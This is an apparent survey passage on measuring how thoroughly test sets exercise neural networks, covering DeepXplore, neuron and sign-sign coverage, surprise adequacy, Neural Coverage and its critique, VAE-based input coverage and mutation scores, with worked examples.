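The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1, two networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9, the network meant to differ from them gives it 0.8, and the chosen neuron outputs 0. The score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.0. If a changed picture lowers these probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 and raises the neuron's output to 2, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.

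DeepXplore finds such changes by *gradient ascent*. It calculates how much the score would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Training uses nearly the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the input. When the dissenter gives a different answer from the others, DeepXplore adds the picture to the test set, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to the next starting input. It stops once coverage reaches the level the tester asked for.

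Pei and colleagues combined the two goals because inputs that activate new neurons may not expose any errors, and a search for disagreements alone can produce many variations of the same error.

The changed inputs must also stay realistic. For images, the tool could brighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would still work.

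### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (photographs), images from a car's camera paired with the driver's steering angles, PDF files, and Android apps. The networks for PDF files and Android apps detect malicious files.

| Task | Disagreements found from 2,000 starting inputs | Neuron coverage of 10 random test inputs |
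|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering | 1,720 to 1,930 | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| PDF files | 789 to 1,253 | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Android apps | 2,000 | 10% to 28.6% |

On average, DeepXplore needed less than a second on a laptop to find an input on which the networks disagreed. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left when shown an image of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. With the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a network get them wrong.

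Pei and colleagues also used the generated inputs to improve accuracy and to find mislabelled training data. They added 100 of the inputs, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to the training data of three digit-recognition networks. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with random or adversarial inputs. In a separate experiment, they relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones. They then generated inputs that a cleanly trained network classified as 9 and the corrupted one classified as 1, and searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

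The coverage goal's contribution is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on digits three times with the goal on and three times with it off. Turning it on raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The measured diversity of the inputs rose by 7% to 30%, which Pei and colleagues consider the main benefit. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and its starting image, which does not necessarily show how much the generated images differ from one another.

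Using networks to check each other also has limits. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that the method passed some inputs that all the networks got wrong, and flagged several that had been classified correctly. Networks built by the same people from the same data are likely to share errors. The method also slows down when networks are very similar. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by a single image out of 60,000.

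The ten random inputs in the table executed every line of the Python code for all 15 networks, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure than code coverage of how comprehensive a test set is. However, a low score is not necessarily informative, and these scores are low partly because the threshold was 0.75.

Their second experiment, which compared pairs of images on LeNet-5, is better evidence. LeNet-5 is a digit network with 268 neurons by their count, and each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of different digits therefore covered about 121 neurons (45%), and a pair of the same digit about 94 (35%). *NCCR* (2025) found the same tendency in the activations of 1,000 digit images. So neuron coverage does rise with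 the variety of the inputs, at least when the test set is tiny.

### Dividing up the activation range

One threshold per neuron is a coarse measure, because activations of 0.1 and 50 can count the same. *DeepGauge* proposed finer criteria. Most of them use each neuron's *activation range*, the interval between its lowest and highest activation on the training data.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and a tester runs three test inputs:

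| Neuron | Activation range | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 2 to 7 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| C | 0 to 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is 3/3.

*K-multisection coverage* divides each range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. With k = 5, the sections for A are 2 wide. The activations 1 and 3 fall into different sections and 12 lies outside the range, so the tests reach two sections. For B they also reach two, because 2.5 and 2.8 fall into the same section. For C they reach one. The total is 5 of 15 sections, or 33%.

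Each neuron has two regions outside the range, one below and one above. *Boundary coverage* is the fraction of these regions that the tests reach. Only A's value of 12 falls into one, so coverage is 1/6. *Strong activation coverage* includes only the upper regions, so it is 1/3.

*Top-k coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and k = 1. If B is the most active on test 1 and A is the most active on tests 2 and 3, coverage is 2/3 because C is never the most active. Computing top-k coverage doesn't require the training data.

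The same three tests therefore score from 17% to 100%. The criteria's names are not fully standardised. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as multisection-covered only if the tests reach all of its sections, which would give 0/3 here. Their boundary coverage uses only the upper limit, making it the same as strong activation coverage.

Some of the scores can't reach 100%. A ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so if its lowest activation in training was already zero, no test can reach the region below. If A and C are ReLU neurons, boundary coverage in the example can't exceed 4/6. Full k-multisection coverage takes at least k inputs, because each input reaches at most one section per neuron. The default in MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing*, a software library for testing networks, is 100 sections. Similarly, full top-1 coverage of a layer with 128 neurons takes at least 128 inputs.

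The upper limit of a range can depend on one unusual training image, which Woo, Shin and colleagues call a critical flaw of strong activation coverage. If a single training image had raised A to 40, test 3 would fall within the range, and strong activation coverage in the example would drop from 1/3 to zero, even with the same network and tests. Exceeding the limits can also require unrealistic inputs. When Sun and colleagues generated tests to exceed them on a large photograph classifier, they had to alter the images far more than for their own criterion.

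### Testing the effect of one neuron on another

All of these criteria measure neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues instead adapted *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), the Level A rule for airborne software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself.

Their example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", which has three conditions:

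| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Every condition and the outcome take both values in tests 1 and 2 alone. But all three conditions change between those tests, so comparing them doesn't show which condition changed the outcome. Only the first condition changes between tests 2 and 3, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

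In the neural version, called *sign-sign coverage*, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. A neuron is "on" if its weighted sum is zero or above and "off" if it is negative. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons if

- the condition neuron switches between on and off,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
- the decision neuron switches.

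In the small network from the first section, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) produce these weighted sums:

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14, 12, 8 |

Only the first neuron switches in the first hidden layer, while the first and third switch in the second. The two inputs therefore cover two of the nine pairs that connect the hidden layers. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1), which gave 100% neuron coverage, cover none of the nine because all three neurons in the first hidden layer switch at once.

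The example also shows that sign-sign coverage can credit an effect to the wrong neuron. MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, but sign-sign coverage only requires that the other neurons stay on or stay off. The second neuron in the first hidden layer counts as on for both inputs, yet its value rises from 0 to 2. Because its weight is −7, this rise pushes the next layer's first neuron down to −14. If only the first neuron in the first hidden layer had switched off, the sum would have been 0, which still counts as on.

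Because a neuron's on/off state doesn't capture everything, Sun and colleagues define three companion criteria in which a large change in a neuron's value can replace an on/off switch in the condition, the decision or both. The tester decides what counts as large. They also prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. The most demanding criterion requires a test for every on/off pattern of the whole network. Six neurons have at most 64 patterns, but each additional neuron doubles that maximum, so the criterion is impossible to meet for a network of realistic size.

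Sekhon proposes a criterion for combinations of neurons within a layer. For two neurons in one layer and one in the next, it requires tests that put each pair among the three in all four on/off combinations. For the clown picture in the first section, this would require an input that activates "nose" and "red" together. On three digit-recognition networks, 550 generated inputs reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average, but only 31% on this criterion.

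### What the criteria cost to compute

Plain neuron coverage takes little compute to measure. Each test input passes through the network once, as in an accuracy measurement, and the tester records whether each neuron was activated. Top-k coverage also requires ranking the neurons within each layer.

The criteria based on activation ranges also require a pass over the training data, which is quick for 60,000 digits but takes longer for the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Pei and colleagues report about 0.12 seconds per image for a prediction and a gradient on VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, so a pass that handled one image at a time would take at most 40 hours. The tester has to do this only once per network. Recording coverage for 100 sections per neuron in Pei and colleagues' largest network, which has 94,059 neurons, takes 9.4 million yes-or-no entries, which an ordinary computer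 can easily store.

Sign-sign coverage takes much more computation because it involves pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons. A test set of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs. One of Sun and colleagues' digit networks has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, which gives 378 neurons and 22,852 pairs between neighbouring layers. Random inputs rarely switch exactly one neuron, so Sun and colleagues generate inputs with a linear programming solver, a program that finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. One call took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds on a laptop, so this network would take about four and a half hours if every pair needed just one call.

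Sun and colleagues reduced the work by considering only each neuron's ten strongest incoming connections, which would cut the time to about 36 minutes and gave similar coverage. Even that doesn't scale to VGG-16, which has nearly 17 million neuron pairs between two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons each. For VGG-16, they used a gradient search similar to DeepXplore's, treated groups of neurons as single conditions, and tested a random sample of 2,000 pairs.

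### How quickly plain coverage saturates

With a threshold of 0, plain neuron coverage often can't distinguish a thorough test set from a poor one. If it could, the more computationally demanding criteria would be unnecessary.

*Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) describes a frequently cited demonstration by Sun's group. The researchers picked 25 images at random from the MNIST test set, and whenever a neuron was not activated, they sampled a value for it between 0 and 0.1. This gave complete coverage. Sekhon cites the same result as "close to 100%" for 25 random inputs and doesn't mention the sampled values. The activation of a hidden neuron follows from the input, so the sampled values were presumably for neurons in the input layer, which hold the pixels. In that case the researchers turned black pixels very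 dark grey, and since most of a digit image is black, the 25 images were no longer ordinary test images.

Sun and colleagues later measured the coverage of ten digit-recognition networks using only unaltered test images of zeros. Neuron coverage was already above 90% for all ten networks, and two-section coverage was above 90% as well. Sign-sign coverage started much lower and rose steadily as they added the other digits. With nearly a thousand images and a threshold of 0, the difference that Pei and colleagues saw between two images of the same digit and two of different digits had almost disappeared.

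Sekhon needed even fewer inputs to reach 100%. Two inputs generated by DeepXplore's own code, with a threshold of 0, covered all of LeNet-1, the smallest of Pei's digit networks, and the tool found many more disagreements afterwards. Sekhon attributes the rapid coverage to nearly all of this network's neurons being active for most inputs. Counting by channel probably contributes, because a channel's average is above zero if any of its positions is.

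Pei and colleagues found much lower coverage, with ten random inputs never covering more than 34% of a network. For LeNet-1, ten inputs covered 32.7%, and even the full test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%. These figures don't contradict Sekhon's result, because Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 and scaled the outputs where the layers' ranges differed. A neuron with a small output on every image is covered by the first image under Sekhon's rule, but may never be covered under theirs. Sekhon's two inputs were also generated by a search, but that can't explain why 10,000 images covered so much less than those two.

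Sekhon's paper gives the average neuron coverage of ten random inputs on the three digit networks as 30.5%, with a threshold of 0. Pei and colleagues' three figures for ten random inputs, 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%, also average exactly 30.5%. Most likely the number comes from their table and the threshold should be 0.75.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer go further in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, writing that a single test case can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises all neurons "to some degree". They don't give a threshold. The claim holds if a neuron counts as exercised whenever it calculates an output, as a line of code does whenever it runs. It also holds for ReLU neurons if an output of zero is enough. If the output must exceed zero, the claim holds for activation functions whose output is always positive, but not in general for ReLU neurons.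 For example, the input (0, 1) covers only four of the six neurons in the small network from the first section.

| Source | Test inputs | What counts as exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezzecchi and colleagues | Any one input | Any output | 100% |
| Sekhon, LeNet-1 | 2 generated inputs | Above 0 | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues, ten digit networks | All test images of a zero | Weighted sum of 0 or above | Over 90% |
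| Pei and colleagues, LeNet-1 | 10 random images | Above 0.75 | 32.7% |
| Pei and colleagues, LeNet-1 | All 10,000 test images | Above 0.75 | 57.7% |

A higher threshold delays saturation but doesn't reliably prevent it. At the same threshold of 0.75, the full test set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons in the networks that check them.

Another option is to keep the simple criterion and record how many tests cover each neuron. DNNCov, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), reports the minimum, maximum, average and spread of these counts. Suppose two test sets of 1,000 images both reach 100% coverage, but one activates a certain neuron 400 times and the other only once. The tester can see from the counts that the second set needs more images that activate that neuron.

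## Choosing among other measures of test adequacy

A test input can activate each neuron by an amount seen in training and still produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Measures that count neurons one at a time miss such inputs. Researchers have therefore tried to compare whole patterns of activation, measure the variety of the inputs themselves, and check whether a test set can detect deliberate damage to the network.

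### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how much a network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. They expect a network to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, and argue that a good test set should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones.

The tester runs the training data through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer. The list of activations for one input is its *activation trace*. The tester then records the trace of each test input and calculates that input's *surprise* in one of two ways.

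*Likelihood-based surprise* depends on how densely the training traces lie around the new one. A technique called kernel density estimation puts a small bell curve, K, around every training trace and averages the heights of these curves at the new trace:

density(x) = average of K(trace of x − trace of xᵢ) over all training inputs xᵢ

surprise(x) = −log density(x)

Suppose the layer has one neuron, its activations on three training inputs were 1, 2 and 3, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. A test input with an activation of 2 has a density of 0.294 and a surprise of 1.2. For an activation of 6, the density falls to 0.0015 and the surprise rises to 6.5.

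For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare each test input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. An image classified as a 3 may resemble the training images overall but be unusual among those classified as 3s.

*Distance-based surprise* takes three steps:

1. Among training inputs with the same answer, find the trace nearest to the test input's. Call the distance a.
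2. From that training trace, find the nearest one with a different answer. Call the distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two training images that the network classifies as a 3 have the traces (0, 0) and (1, 0), and one that it classifies as an 8 has the trace (5, 3). A new image classified as a 3 has the trace (1, 2). The nearest training 3 is (1, 0), which is 2 away from the new trace and 5 away from the 8, so the new image's surprise is 2/5 = 0.4. Another new image classified as a 3 has the trace (4, 4). The nearest training 3 is again (1, 0), now 5 away, so the surprise is 5/5 = 1. This trace is much closer to the 8 than to either 3, so the network's answer is suspect. The method suits only classifiers, because a network that outputs a steering angle has no classes to compare.

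To turn either score into *surprise coverage*, the tester picks an upper bound, divides the range from zero to that bound into equal buckets, and computes the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With a bound of 2 and four buckets, the scores 0.4 and 1 fill two buckets, so coverage is 50%. Scores above the bound don't count, because an input can be extremely surprising just because it is irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets, and each input fills at most one, so full coverage requires at least 1,000 inputs.

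Surprise coverage requires the training inputs and access to the network's activations, but no labels for the test inputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 ordinary digit images had a distance-based surprise coverage of 46%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 72.3%, while neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy was lower on more surprising images, as they had expected.

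Surprise measurements depend heavily on the layer used. Kim and colleagues used likelihood-based surprise to separate adversarial examples from ordinary digits, scoring the separation on a scale where guessing gets 50%. For one kind of attack, the score was 99.5% with an early layer but only 38% with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were less surprising than the ordinary images. They also chose the upper bounds on surprise by hand. For likelihood-based coverage, these ranged from 5 for a steering network to 2,000 for the digit network, which makes coverage hard to compare between networks.

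*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out that both methods also have trouble with large training sets, because they compare every test input with all the training traces. For ImageNet, with a million training images and 50,000 test images, that can mean 50 billion comparisons. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to compute distance-based coverage for one such test set, compared with several minutes for simpler criteria. A later variant saves time by storing a table for each class of how each pair of neurons varies together, but with 1,000 classes and 27,560 neurons, the tables would hold about 760 billion numbers. The likelihood-based method also produced infinite values on some adversarial examples, probably because very large activations went into an exponential function.

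### Neural Coverage

In a 2023 conference paper, Yuan and colleagues proposed a different measure, *Neural Coverage* (NLC). They objected that earlier criteria sort continuous activations into a few states and mostly treat neurons separately, although the neurons in a layer work together. They also wanted a measure that had no thresholds or other settings to choose and that testers could update quickly after each new input.

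NLC measures how widely the activations in a layer spread, and how strongly they vary together. For one neuron, the spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the neuron's mean activation. For two neurons, i and j, the *covariance* is

cov(i, j) = average of (activation of i − mean of i) × (activation of j − mean of j)

The variances and covariances of a layer with m neurons form an m × m table, the *covariance matrix*. The layer's score is

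NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute values of all entries) / m²

The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLCs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test inputs give activations of 10 and −10 for the first neuron and 4 and −4 for the second. The variances are 100 and 16, and the covariance is 40. The covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the layer's NLC is (100 + 16 + 40 + 40)/4 = 49.

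Computing NLC requires only the activations. Training data can supply a starting matrix, but the method works without it.

To evaluate the measure, Yuan and colleagues compared three test sets for each of several networks. The first was the ordinary test set, which has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The other two contained copies of 100 randomly chosen test images with faint noise added. One was as large as the ordinary set and the other ten times as large. They reasoned that the ordinary set was the most diverse and should score highest. NLC ranked it first for all six combinations of three image networks and two datasets, and for a text network. Most older criteria gave the highest score to the larger set of noisy copies. For one CIFAR-10 network, the ordinary set raised 100-section coverage 8.5 percentage points above the level reached by the training data,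 and the noisy sets raised it 27 to 28 points.

### Three properties of a coverage measure

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the measure and its evaluation in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two of the five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also proposed surprise adequacy. The critique argues that any coverage measure should have three properties:

- Adding tests never lowers the score. If test set Y contains all of test set X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
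- The order of the tests makes no difference.
- The score has a known maximum, so that testers can set a target and know when to stop.

Neuron coverage has all three, because a covered neuron stays covered when more tests are added, and the share of neurons covered can't exceed 100%. Surprise scores have no maximum, but dividing the range below a fixed bound into buckets gives the measure a maximum.

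NLC's formula, as written, has only the second property. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is zero and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set scores lower, although it contains every test in the smaller one and may add important borderline cases.

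Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises and otherwise discard the new inputs. This makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100 because the program discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured how much order matters by shuffling two test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it for ImageNet. A difference of that size wouldn't reverse Yuan and colleagues' comparisons on ImageNet, where the ordinary test set scored at least 14 times as high as the noisy copies. But it could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets, or hide the effect of adding a few useful tests.

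NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or tell from a score of 49 how much remains to be tested. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for generating tests, since a program that does this only needs a number it can increase. They think a continuous measure with the right properties might be possible. For example, the gap between a neuron's highest and lowest activations stays at 20 when activations of +5 and −5 are added to activations of +10 and −10. It never falls as tests are added and doesn't depend on their order, but it also has no maximum, and it ignores everything between the two extremes.

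Summing NLC over layers can also let one layer dominate the total. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer always contributed more than 89%. Variance depends on the scale of the activations, which can be arbitrary. If an engineer multiplies a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the first layer's NLC becomes 100 times as large. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, but one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

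Adding up the matrix's entries also loses information about how the neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for three neurons, each with variances of 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of both matrices add up to 16, so NLC doesn't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant instead, a standard measure of the volume over which the data spread, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and would share NLC's other defects. It is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, so any test set of up to 4,096 inputs would score zero on a layer of 4,096 neurons.

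### Coverage, diversity and the case for NLC

The disagreement over the evaluation is about what coverage should mean. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set full of unusual cases can be very diverse and still leave most ordinary cases untested. People's judgments of which inputs are alike may also not match the network's activations, since an adversarial example can look the same as the original and produce very different activations.

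They tested whether noisy copies of 100 images are less diverse than the full CIFAR-10 test set. They compared activation histograms using a measure that is zero when two histograms match. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images scored 0.00006 and copies of 100 very similar images scored 0.011, so the random selection preserved the overall pattern far better. This doesn't seem to directly refute the original ranking, because a histogram only shows how often neurons take each value, and 100 images can reproduce it fairly well without containing most of the situations in 10,000 images.

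Kim and colleagues also dispute the use of adversarial examples as a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues expected a good measure to score a set of adversarial examples above the ordinary test set, and 1,000 images with harmless adversarial changes below it. NLC met both expectations. Kim and colleagues argue that a set of only adversarial examples may reveal many failures but is too narrow to deserve high coverage, and that harmless changes can still be useful because they move images closer to the boundary between two answers.

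Kim and colleagues provide a counterexample. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and a set with harmless changes detected 46. The difference is small, and they appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it. The result still shows that harmless changes do not always weaken a test set.

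Yuan and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. According to the critique, they addressed NLC's lack of a maximum in their original paper by arguing that coverage of networks is not directly comparable with code coverage and that developers should aim for higher values. That is reasonable advice for generating tests, but testers still wouldn't know when to stop. The objections to the formula follow from arithmetic and seem to rule out using NLC as a stopping rule. The objections to the experiments don't settle whether it is a useful measure of variety.

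### Input distribution coverage

Surprise adequacy and NLC both use the network's activations, so retraining the network can change a test set's score even when the tests stay the same. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) illustrates this with neuron coverage. The same tests can score far higher on a network whose activation function is always positive than on an equally accurate network whose function can output negative values.

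*Input distribution coverage*, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed in 2023, avoids this by measuring the variety of the inputs. It relies on a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a separate model in which an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training pushes these numbers, the *latent variables*, to capture the main ways in which inputs differ. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) gives the example of a variable that represents the thickness of a handwritten digit.

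A tester trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the training inputs, encodes every test input, and divides each latent variable's range into sections. Coverage is the share of possible combinations of sections that occur in the test set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) calls this *t-way coverage*, where t is the number of variables in each combination.

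Suppose the variables are thickness, slant and width, with three sections each. There are three pairs of variables and nine combinations for each pair, so 2-way coverage has 27 targets. A thin, upright, narrow digit covers three of them: thin and upright, thin and narrow, and upright and narrow. A thick, upright, narrow digit adds only two, because "upright and narrow" is already covered. Together, the two digits cover 5 of the 27 targets, or about 19%.

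Byun and colleagues use a closely related measure, *manifold combination coverage*, that counts combinations of all the variables at once. If each of d variables is divided into k sections, there are kᵈ targets. Eight variables with ten sections each would give 100 million targets, far more than any realistic test set could cover. Counting combinations of only two variables at a time gives 2,800 targets, but a test set that covers them all could still miss an error that occurs only when three features coincide.

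Measuring input coverage requires neither labels nor access to the tested network, so a team can compare test sets before the network exists and keep using the same coverage figure even if it retrains the network every day. Testers can also use the decoder to turn a combination that no test covers into an image, which shows them what kind of input is missing. According to Guo and colleagues, the tool CIT4DNN generates new tests from such combinations.

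This measure depends on whether the VAE has learned the right features. Nobody can choose which feature each variable represents, and a VAE may ignore a small detail that matters greatly to the tested network, such as a thin crack in an X-ray image. If the training data contain no night photographs, nothing in them would lead the VAE to learn a variable for darkness, and a test set without night photographs can still get a high score. A test set can also miss rare values and still score highly, because Byun and colleagues choose the sections so that each holds an equal share of the training data. With three sections, the thickest 1% of digits share a section with the rest of the thickest third.

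Testers also have to exclude invalid inputs, because an encoder will assign even random noise to some combination of sections, which may then count as newly covered. Invalid inputs affect other measures too. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that they raised measured coverage from 0.692 to 0.808, and it uses a VAE to keep generated tests within the range of valid inputs.

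### Mutation score

Another way to judge a test set is to damage the network deliberately and check whether the tests detect the damage. Suppose the landing-speed program correctly adds 15 knots for ice, and an engineer makes a copy that subtracts 15 knots instead. Both versions would give the same outputs on the fifty tests without ice, so those tests wouldn't detect the damage. The damaged copy is called a *mutant*, and a test set *kills* the mutant if it distinguishes the mutant from the original. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

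A test set for a classifier usually counts as killing a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one input that the original network classifies correctly. Testers therefore need labels as well as the ability to alter the network. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the mutation score depends on the formula. The original network correctly classifies four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant misclassifies the first two, and another misclassifies all four.

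| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants killed | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Share of classes killed, over all mutants | (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) | 0.25 |
| Average share of mutants that each image kills | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 | 0.75 |

The class-based formula, which comes from *DeepMutation*, counts the digit classes in which each mutant makes an error. These are 3 and 5 for one mutant and 3, 5 and 7 for the other. The images show only three of the ten digits, so this test set couldn't have scored more than 0.3. The formula therefore rewards testing every class, whereas a single image is enough to kill a mutant under the usual formula.

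The average lacks the first property in Kim and colleagues' list. If the tester adds an image that both mutants classify correctly, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.6, even though no image was removed. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out that a test set scores highly on this formula only if many of its images each kill most of the mutants. In an earlier study that used the formula, complete test sets scored only 0.059 to 0.33.

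Engineers can create mutants before or after training. The tool DeepMutation++ alters the trained network, for example by changing some weights or disabling neurons. DeepCrime instead alters the training program or data and trains a new network. It makes 24 types of changes that imitate real mistakes by developers, such as choosing a bad learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights.

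Altering the trained network takes far less time. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the tools on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. However, DeepCrime's mutants seem more realistic. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski report in *TensorMutation* (2026) that in their own earlier comparison, DeepCrime's mutants resembled real faults more closely than those of DeepMutation++.

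Retraining also makes it harder to decide whether a test set has killed a mutant. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Suppose an engineer runs the original training program five times, and the resulting networks score between 97.9% and 98.4% on the test set. If a mutant scores 98.0%, the mutation could have lowered its score, or the difference could be due to chance. Comparing individual answers doesn't help, because even two networks trained by the original program will disagree on some images.

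DeepCrime therefore trains the original and each mutant many times and uses a statistical test to decide whether they differ. With 20 trainings each, 101 mutants and the original would take 2,040 training runs. The result also depends on the number of runs, since the test may detect a small difference with 50 runs but not with 10. If the statistical test compares average accuracy, adding test inputs can even make a killed mutant survive, because inputs whose results vary randomly between runs can obscure a difference that was clear before.

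The choice of mutants matters too. Some are so badly damaged that almost any input kills them, and others behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. DeepMutation++ discards mutants with less than 90% of the original's accuracy and those killed by more than 20% of the test inputs. DeepCrime's developers run the whole training set through the mutants to find those that are trivial, redundant or impossible to kill. Without such filtering, the score may only reflect how easy the mutants are to kill, rather than how good the tests are.

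Ahmed and colleagues tried to make realistic mutants without retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs of original and retrained networks, used most of the pairs to train a model that predicts how a given training mistake would change a network's weights, and kept the rest for testing. On 12 real faults, the model's mutants behaved significantly more like the faulty networks than DeepMutation++'s mutants did. They weren't significantly better than DeepCrime's mutants or random weight changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the learned predictions contribute. The experiments covered only simple networks without convolutional layers.

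### Choosing a measure

The measures differ in what a tester must have before starting:

| Measure | Training data | Labels for the tests | Access to the network | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage | Yes | No | Activations | Layer, upper bound, buckets |
| NLC | Optional | No | Activations | None |
| Input distribution coverage | Yes, to train the VAE | No | None | Variables, sections, size of combinations |
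| Mutation score, damage after training | Not to make the mutants | Usually | Weights | Type and amount of damage |
| Mutation score, damage before training | Yes, with labels | Usually | Training program | Type of damage, number of trainings |

Until recently, trying several of these measures meant installing a separate research program for each, and some of those programs no longer worked or had never been public. ADEPT, the tool by Kao and colleagues, runs most of the measures through one command. It includes neuron counting, both kinds of surprise, input distribution coverage and both kinds of mutation, but not NLC. It also offers *decision boundary coverage*, which searches for points where the network switches from one answer to another and measures how well the tests cover them.

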